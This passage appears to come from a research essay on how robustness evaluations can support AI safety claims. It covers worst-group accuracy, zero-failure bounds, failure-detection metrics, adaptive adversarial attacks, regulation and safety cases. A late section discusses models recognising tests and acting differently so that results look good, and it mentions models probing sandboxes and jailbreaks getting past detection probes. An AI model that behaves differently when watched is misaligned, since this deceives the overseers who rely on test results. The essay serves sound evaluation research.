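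However, the baseline's lead in ProbeDrift is larger than any in DomainBed, where ERM trained on the same data as the other methods and mostly scored close to them. ProbeDrift's baseline, MSP, does not train on labelled answers, so it cannot overfit to them. On short answers, it beat nearly every trained method under shift, often by a wide margin.

The close link between ID and OOD performance does not recur either. Across the 11 trained methods that Stacey and colleagues tested on Llama's short answers, the correlation between ID and leave-one-out PRR is about 0.4. For the last setting it is about −0.2. These estimates are rough because they come from eleven methods with one seed each, but they are far from the almost perfect linear relationship on ImageNetV2. A developer who picks a probe by its validation score on familiar data may therefore learn little about how it will perform on other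 data.

The benefits of scale are also harder to test for probes. In vision, a developer could often gain more from a better backbone than from a new method. A probe's backbone is the model it monitors, so the developer can choose which layer to probe but can't easily replace the model. ProbeDrift covers only models with up to 9 billion parameters. Kramár and colleagues worked with a much more capable model, and their first probes still failed when the prompts got longer.

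## What an evaluation must measure to support a safety claim

A safety claim needs different evidence from a ranking of training methods. A ranking compares the methods' accuracy, usually averaged over several datasets. A safety claim is true if one trained system fails rarely enough under stated conditions. More runs might confirm CORAL's small lead over ERM on DomainBed's real images, but CORAL's networks would still misclassify more than a third of the images from new domains. Conversely, two methods could tie at 99.9% accuracy and both be good enough for the intended use.

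How rare failures must be depends on how much harm they cause. An evaluation therefore has to estimate a quantity that someone can compare with a limit, and the claims its result can support depend on which quantity it estimates.

### Averages and worst groups

Let A_g be a model's accuracy on group g, and q_g the group's share of all cases. Average OOD accuracy and worst-group accuracy are

$$\bar{A} = \sum_g q_g A_g, \qquad A_{\min} = \min_g A_g$$

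If the groups are whole domains, such as hospitals, the second formula gives worst-domain accuracy. In an invented example, a developer has to choose between two models when one group makes up 95% of cases and the other 5%.

| Model | Common group (%) | Rare group (%) | Average (%) | Worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99 | 60 | 97.05 | 60 |
| B | 98 | 80 | 97.10 | 80 |

In 10,000 cases, model A makes 295 errors, 200 of them among the 500 people in the rare group. Model B makes 290 errors, 100 of them in that group. Their average accuracy differs by 0.05 percentage points, which would count as a tie on any benchmark in this field, but model B is 20 points more accurate on the rare group, where both models do worst.

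The average predicts the total number of errors well as long as the mix of cases stays the same. If the rare group grows to 20% of cases, model B leads by 94.4% to 91.2%, and if it shrinks to 1%, model A leads by 98.6% to 97.8%. The models break even when the rare group makes up 1/21 of cases, or 4.8%, so they nearly tie on this test set only because of its mix of cases.

Worst-group accuracy, which group-robust training targets directly, is the lowest accuracy a model can have on any mix of the same groups. It doesn't cover groups that nobody has labelled, such as the patients with pleural conditions whom OODSelect found among the chest X-rays. It is also noisy. A random test set of 1,000 cases would contain about 50 from the rare group, and an accuracy of 80% measured on 50 cases has a standard error of 5.7 points. When there are many groups, the lowest measured accuracy also tends to be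 too low, for the same reason that the best result of many runs tends to be too high. If 20 groups have the same true accuracy and each measurement has a standard error of three points, the lowest of the 20 will be about 5.6 points too low on average.

### The worst case over a set of shifts

A broader target is the lowest accuracy under any distribution Q in a set U of shifts that the developer wants to allow for:

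$$A_U = \min_{Q \in U} \; P_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[f(x) = y\big]$$

If U contains every mix of the two groups above, this is worst-group accuracy. If the developer has good reason to think the rare group will make up between 1% and 20% of cases, the worst-case accuracy is 91.2% for model A and 94.4% for model B. U could also contain fog, new cameras or any image change below a certain size.

Knowing A_U would support a strong claim because it covers every condition in U. But someone still has to show that the conditions of use stay inside U, and this takes knowledge of the hospital or the road, which no benchmark can supply. A_U is also hard to compute when U is large, so testers usually have to search for bad cases. The search can miss some, so the lowest accuracy they find is only an upper limit on A_U.

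### A bound on the probability of failure

For rare and serious failures, accuracy is too coarse. The useful statement is that the probability of failure is below some limit p with a given confidence. Suppose a system completes n independent trials without failing. If its true failure probability is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

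$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 1,000 trials and no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3%. A service that handles a million requests a day could have this record and still fail about 3,000 times a day. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure. A single failure in the 1,000 trials would raise the bound to about 0.47%.

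The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If a tester writes 50 requests and rewords each one 20 times, and the rewordings of a request all succeed or fail together, there are effectively 50 trials and the bound is 5.8%. A developer also cannot fix the failures found in a set of trials, run the same set again and treat the clean record as evidence, because those trials have influenced the system.

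The trials must also resemble deployment. Suppose 5% of real cases are of a kind that the trials left out. The system could fail on all of them without affecting the test result, so 1,000 trials without a failure can only show that the overall failure rate is below 0.95 × 0.3% + 5%, or about 5.3%. Running more trials of the same kind would never bring this bound below 5%.

### Letting the system abstain

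A system doesn't have to answer every case. It can compute a confidence score s(x) and hand a case to a person when the score falls below a threshold τ. The relevant quantities are then its coverage, which is the share of cases it answers, and its error on those cases:

$$c(\tau) = P\big[s(x) \ge \tau\big], \qquad r(\tau) = P\big[f(x) \ne y \mid s(x) \ge \tau\big]$$

If model A's score identified the rare group perfectly, the model could abstain on that 5% of cases and cut its error on answered cases from 2.95% to 1%. Everyone in the rare group would then wait for a human decision. If that group grew to 20% of cases, the error on answered cases would stay at 1%, but the reviewers would have four times as much work. An error rate with abstention is therefore hard to interpret without the abstention rate, preferably reported for each group.

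Researchers have studied such scores under several names and evaluated them in incompatible ways. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) argues that all of them should serve the same purpose, catching the classifier's mistakes. Tests of OOD detection, for instance, usually reward a score for separating unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. Suppose a classifier that tells apes from bears correctly labels an ape of a breed it never saw in training. The usual OOD test would reward a detector for rejecting that image, and would also reward it for accepting a familiar image that the classifier gets wrong. Most of these tests also use only new classes as unfamiliar inputs, leaving out the new cameras, hospitals and kinds of blur that robustness researchers use.

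Another common score is the AUROC for failures, with right and wrong answers as the two classes. It can favour a worse classifier because the classes depend on each classifier's own mistakes. In an invented example, two classifiers each answer four cases, listed from most to least confident. The first gets right, right, wrong, wrong and scores a perfect 1. The second gets right, right, wrong, right and scores 0.67, although it makes half as many mistakes.

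Jaeger and colleagues recommend the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), which averages the error on answered cases over all thresholds. As the first classifier answers one, two, three and then four cases, its error is 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/2, an average of 0.21. The second classifier's error is 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, an average of 0.15. Lower is better, so the classifier with fewer mistakes scores better. Using AURC reversed a published ranking. ConfidNet, which trains an extra network to estimate confidence, had a better reported AUROC than a baseline that averages predictions over 50 random dropouts of the classifier's units. Jaeger and colleagues confirmed this, but the baseline also made the classifier more accurate, and it had the better AURC on both datasets.

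They then compared scores from all these research areas on six image datasets. The table gives AURC, as a percentage, for a transformer pretrained on ImageNet. Maximum softmax is the probability the model assigns to its predicted class. Mahalanobis distance measures how far an embedding lies from the training embeddings.

| Shift | Maximum softmax | Softmax with dropout | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
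| Wildlife photographs, new cameras | 7.1 | 14.5 | 17.0 |
| Tissue slides, new hospital | 6.3 | 30.4 | 9.5 |
| CIFAR-100, new subclasses | 7.0 | 7.6 | 15.8 |
| CIFAR-100, new classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8 | 24.0 | 21.9 |
| House numbers, new classes from CIFAR-10 | 5.3 | 5.2 | 4.9 |

Mahalanobis distance, then the state of the art in OOD detection, did best on the new classes but much worse on the other shifts. Jaeger and colleagues concluded that no method from the literature beat a softmax baseline across a realistic range of failures. This matches the results for ERM in domain generalisation and for token probabilities in ProbeDrift. However, they count the two softmax columns as versions of one baseline, although the errors in those columns differ by a factor of almost five on tissue slides. Someone who had chosen "softmax" in advance could still have picked the worse version.

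They also found that rounding can weaken the usual baseline. At standard 32-bit precision, the softmax probability of a very confident prediction rounds to exactly 1, so the most confident predictions tie and can't be ranked against each other. On CIFAR-10, this happened to 82% of the transformer's predictions. Switching to 64-bit precision raised the AUROC for detecting failures from 85.9% to 94.9% without changing the network, so a new method's nine-point lead over the 32-bit baseline could be due entirely to rounding.

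AURC is still a tool for ranking. It averages over many thresholds, including ones that nobody would use, while a deployed system has only one. Jaeger and colleagues accept that some applications need a single threshold, and note that research often neglects how to choose it. To support a safety claim, an evaluation must fix the threshold before the test and measure the resulting coverage and error under shift.

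### The best detector depends on the representation

A developer may not be able to rely on one well-tested detector everywhere. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, tested 22 detection scores on two kinds of network and found that the best one changed with both the network and the size of the shift. They grouped the unfamiliar datasets into near, mid and far by their distance from the training data in CLIP's embedding space.

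For a convolutional network trained from scratch, scores based on predicted probabilities were best at catching ordinary mistakes, scores based on raw class outputs were best on near shifts, and scores based on the geometry of the embeddings were best on larger shifts. For a fine-tuned transformer, most of the scores that performed best under shift measured how poorly a few main directions of the training embeddings reconstruct a new input's embedding.

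Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier relate these rankings to neural collapse, in which training pulls each class's embeddings close to their mean and aligns the classifier's weights with those means. Similar detectors tended to work best on networks with similar degrees of collapse, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.70. They used this relationship to predict a shortlist of good detectors for a new network without any OOD data. They fitted the predictor on one convolutional architecture, VGG-13, tested it on another, ResNet-18, and measured regret, the gap in performance between the best detector on the shortlist and the best of all 22.

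| Size of shift | Best fixed detector | Random shortlist | Predicted shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 2.08 | 1.46 | 0.93 |
| Mid | 3.56 | 1.38 | 0.88 |
| Far | 2.57 | 1.43 | 0.50 |

The reported 55–80% reduction in regret comes from comparing a predicted shortlist of about eight detectors with the strongest fixed detector. This comparison is uneven because the shortlist is scored by whichever of its detectors turns out best. A random shortlist of the same size achieves between 54% and 81% of the improvement. The predicted shortlist still beats the random one in all three rows, so the measurements of collapse are informative. But a developer has to deploy one detector, or some fixed combination, and the shortlist doesn't identify which of its detectors will perform best.

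The prediction also generalized poorly. On 47 ImageNet models and on fine-tuned transformers, a random shortlist did about as well as one based on the prediction. A safety argument that relies on a detector therefore needs a new test whenever the developer replaces the backbone, even if the task stays the same.

### Attacks adapted to each defence

Research on adversarial attacks had to face the problem of searching for the worst case earlier than most fields. Here U contains every change δ to an image that alters no pixel by more than a small amount ε, and a model's robust accuracy is the share of images that it still classifies correctly after the most damaging change:

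$$A_\varepsilon = P_{(x,y)}\Big[f(x+\delta) = y \;\text{ for all } \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon\Big]$$

Testers can't try every δ, so they follow the gradient of the loss, which indicates how to change each pixel to make the prediction worse. A defence can make this search fail without making the network robust. For example, if it rounds pixel values before they enter the network, the gradient is zero almost everywhere, so the attack can't use it to find the damaging changes that still exist. Researchers call this gradient masking. An adaptive attack takes the defence into account, for instance by replacing the rounding step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.

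Talluri (2026) recounts in *AUTO-ART* how often such attacks overturned published claims. Carlini and Wagner broke a defence called defensive distillation, and Athalye and colleagues broke seven defences from a single 2018 conference. Croce and Hein assembled AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that needs no tuning, and ran it on more than 50 defended models. In all but one case, they measured lower robust accuracy than originally reported, often by more than ten points.

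AutoAttack made comparisons fairer by putting every defence through the same test, but a fixed test can miss failures. Talluri cites a later attack that found more failures than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. Another group studied defences that use a diffusion model to clean an image before classifying it, and found that their robustness collapsed once the attackers computed the gradients correctly and allowed for the defence's randomness. A different team tried nine types of attack at 20 strengths and found that the models' worst-case accuracy fell below random guessing, even though average accuracy across attacks had been improving.

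A standard test is therefore enough to rank defences, but a security claim also needs testers who know how the defence works and try to defeat it. The strength of this evidence depends on their effort, so the report has to state what they knew and how long they tried. A probe meant to detect harmful requests needs the same kind of testing, because good accuracy on last year's jailbreaks is weak evidence that it will catch new ones designed to get past it.

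### What official documents and developers ask for

European law requires robustness without defining a measure of it. Under *Article 15* of the EU AI Act, high-risk AI systems must reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The duty applies from 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I. The European Commission's summary of *Article 15*, which is not legally binding, adds that the instructions for use must declare the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, but does not specify which metrics. A provider who declared average accuracy could describe models A and B above in almost identical terms. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in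 both this article and the corresponding rules for general-purpose models.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* imposes no duties but criticises the evidence more directly. It describes an "evaluation gap" between tests before release and behaviour in the real world, and calls current assessments of capabilities and tendencies unreliable. In one medical study it cites, models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses across more than 300,000 real interactions. It also says that testing before release cannot anticipate every way a model might fail. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* similarly says that benchmarks and audits remain weak at predicting worst-case risk. Both documents in effect reject a high average score as proof of safety, but neither settles what should replace it.

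The most demanding format is the safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. AI developers have borrowed the practice from other safety-critical industries. Test results support particular steps of the argument, which must also explain why those results apply to real use. In 2024, Anthropic sketched such arguments and wrote that the conclusion would ideally be a bound on the probability of catastrophe, but doubted that anyone could give a mathematical guarantee. Part of the difficulty is that no developer can run the three million independent trials of a catastrophe that the zero-failure calculation would require, so a bound would have to rest on several weaker pieces of evidence and on assumptions about how they combine.

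In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover only this kind of training, not deployment. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said the company had introduced a safety case process, with safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and from internal use to release.

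OpenAI's approach improves on a benchmark score by evaluating the safeguards around the model as well as the model itself. It tests these defences adaptively, with teams of its strongest models trying to escape from the sandboxes that contain them. But OpenAI chooses the tests, the limits and most of the reviewers, and outsiders can't repeat the work. The EU's rules will have legal force but don't specify what to measure. Neither OpenAI's approach nor the EU's rules yet give the public a named quantity with a limit and a test that others could run.

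### When a model can recognise the test

According to The Indian Express, OpenAI's guidelines also call for developers to track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and to set thresholds at which such recognition blocks further progress. A model that recognises tests may behave differently in them, so the test and real use become two distributions, as with photographs and sketches. This shift is unusual because the model itself responds to the difference, possibly in whatever way makes the test results look good.

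*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proposes measuring the effect directly, by giving a model the same task under conditions it recognises as a test and under conditions that look like ordinary use. For a behaviour B that either occurs or doesn't, the simplest version of the measure is

$$ED = P(B \mid \text{recognised as a test}) - P(B \mid \text{looks like ordinary use})$$

According to a 2026 report cited in the paper, internal signs that the model recognised a test appeared in about 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in 16% of a test for destructive coding. They appeared in fewer than 1% of real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. These signs don't show that the model changed what it did, so a developer would also have to measure any difference in behaviour.

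Suppose, as an extreme case, that a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and that it recognises 26% of 1,000 trials. If no trial shows a failure, only the 740 unrecognised trials are informative, which raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 0.30% to 0.40%. If the model recognised 95% of the trials, the bound would be 5.8%. These figures are optimistic because they assume that the unrecognised trials are a fair sample of real use, when the trials most likely to elicit misbehaviour may be the easiest to recognise.

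The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute, has some evidence that models can tell safety tests from real use. The institute placed models in the role of a research assistant at an AI company and asked them to sort records of work into tests and real deployment. On standard tasks, the models did little better than chance at telling the institute's simulations from real use of a coding tool. But two Claude models could tell its tests for research sabotage from real use. Making ordinary tasks realistic therefore doesn't guarantee that the crucial ones look real. The institute asked the models directly, though, and they might not consider whether they are being tested unless prompted.

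Test conditions can also differ from real use in ways unrelated to whether the model recognizes a test. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety can differ by about 5–20 points between answer formats, such as multiple choice and free text. Wrapping a model in software that preserved the content of a request did little harm to safety, while software that broke up the request's structure reduced safety by amounts that varied widely among six models. The gap between formats can exceed the difference between two models, so developers should test a model in the format and with the software its users will have, even if it rarely recognizes tests.

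### What a robustness claim should state

A reader needs at least the following to judge whether a result supports a claim of safety:

- The exact system, including the backbone, the threshold for abstaining and any software around the model.
- The conditions the claim covers, and the reason to expect real use to stay within them.
- What counts as a failure, and who or what decides whether one occurred.
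- The quantity measured, its uncertainty and the limit it has to meet, with separate results for each group or domain that matters.
- How the testers drew the cases, how many are independent, and whether any of them influenced training, tuning or the choice of model.
- How often the system abstains, and what happens to those cases.
- Where someone might try to cause failures, what the attackers in the test knew and how much effort they made.
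- Where the model could recognise a test, how its behaviour changes when it does.
- Which changes to the system or its surroundings would require a new test.

The following safety claim for a tumour detector is invented. The developers fixed the network and its threshold, then tested one slide from each of 1,200 tumour patients at four hospitals that had supplied no training data. The detector passed 200 slides to a pathologist and missed no tumour in the other 1,000, which included 250 from each hospital. With 95% confidence, it misses fewer than 0.3% of the tumours it judges by itself among similar patients with the same mix of hospitals. For any one of these hospitals, the data support only a limit of 1.2%. The data give no limit for a fifth hospital that uses a different stain.
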